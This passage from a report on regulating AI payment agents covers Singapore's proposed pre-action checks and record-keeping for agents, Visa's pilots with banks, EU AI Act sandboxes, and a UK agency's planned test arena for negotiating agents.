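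Singapore is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, its financial regulator published a framework for checking each action an agent proposes before it is carried out, and for keeping records for later review. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that this is a proposal and not regulatory guidance. MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026) reports that pilots and sandbox testing will follow. Visa is already preparing for agent payments there with 13 banks and financial technology firms, after early tests with the bank DBS.

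The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes for AI in general, but it doesn't call for trials of agent payments. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has announced a programme closer to the DeepMind proposal, Scaling Trust, which includes a test arena for agents that have to negotiate and cooperate securely. Such an arena could test many agents under the same rules, which the FCA's trials don't seem designed to do. But without customers' money at stake, its results would have the same limits as those of other simulations.
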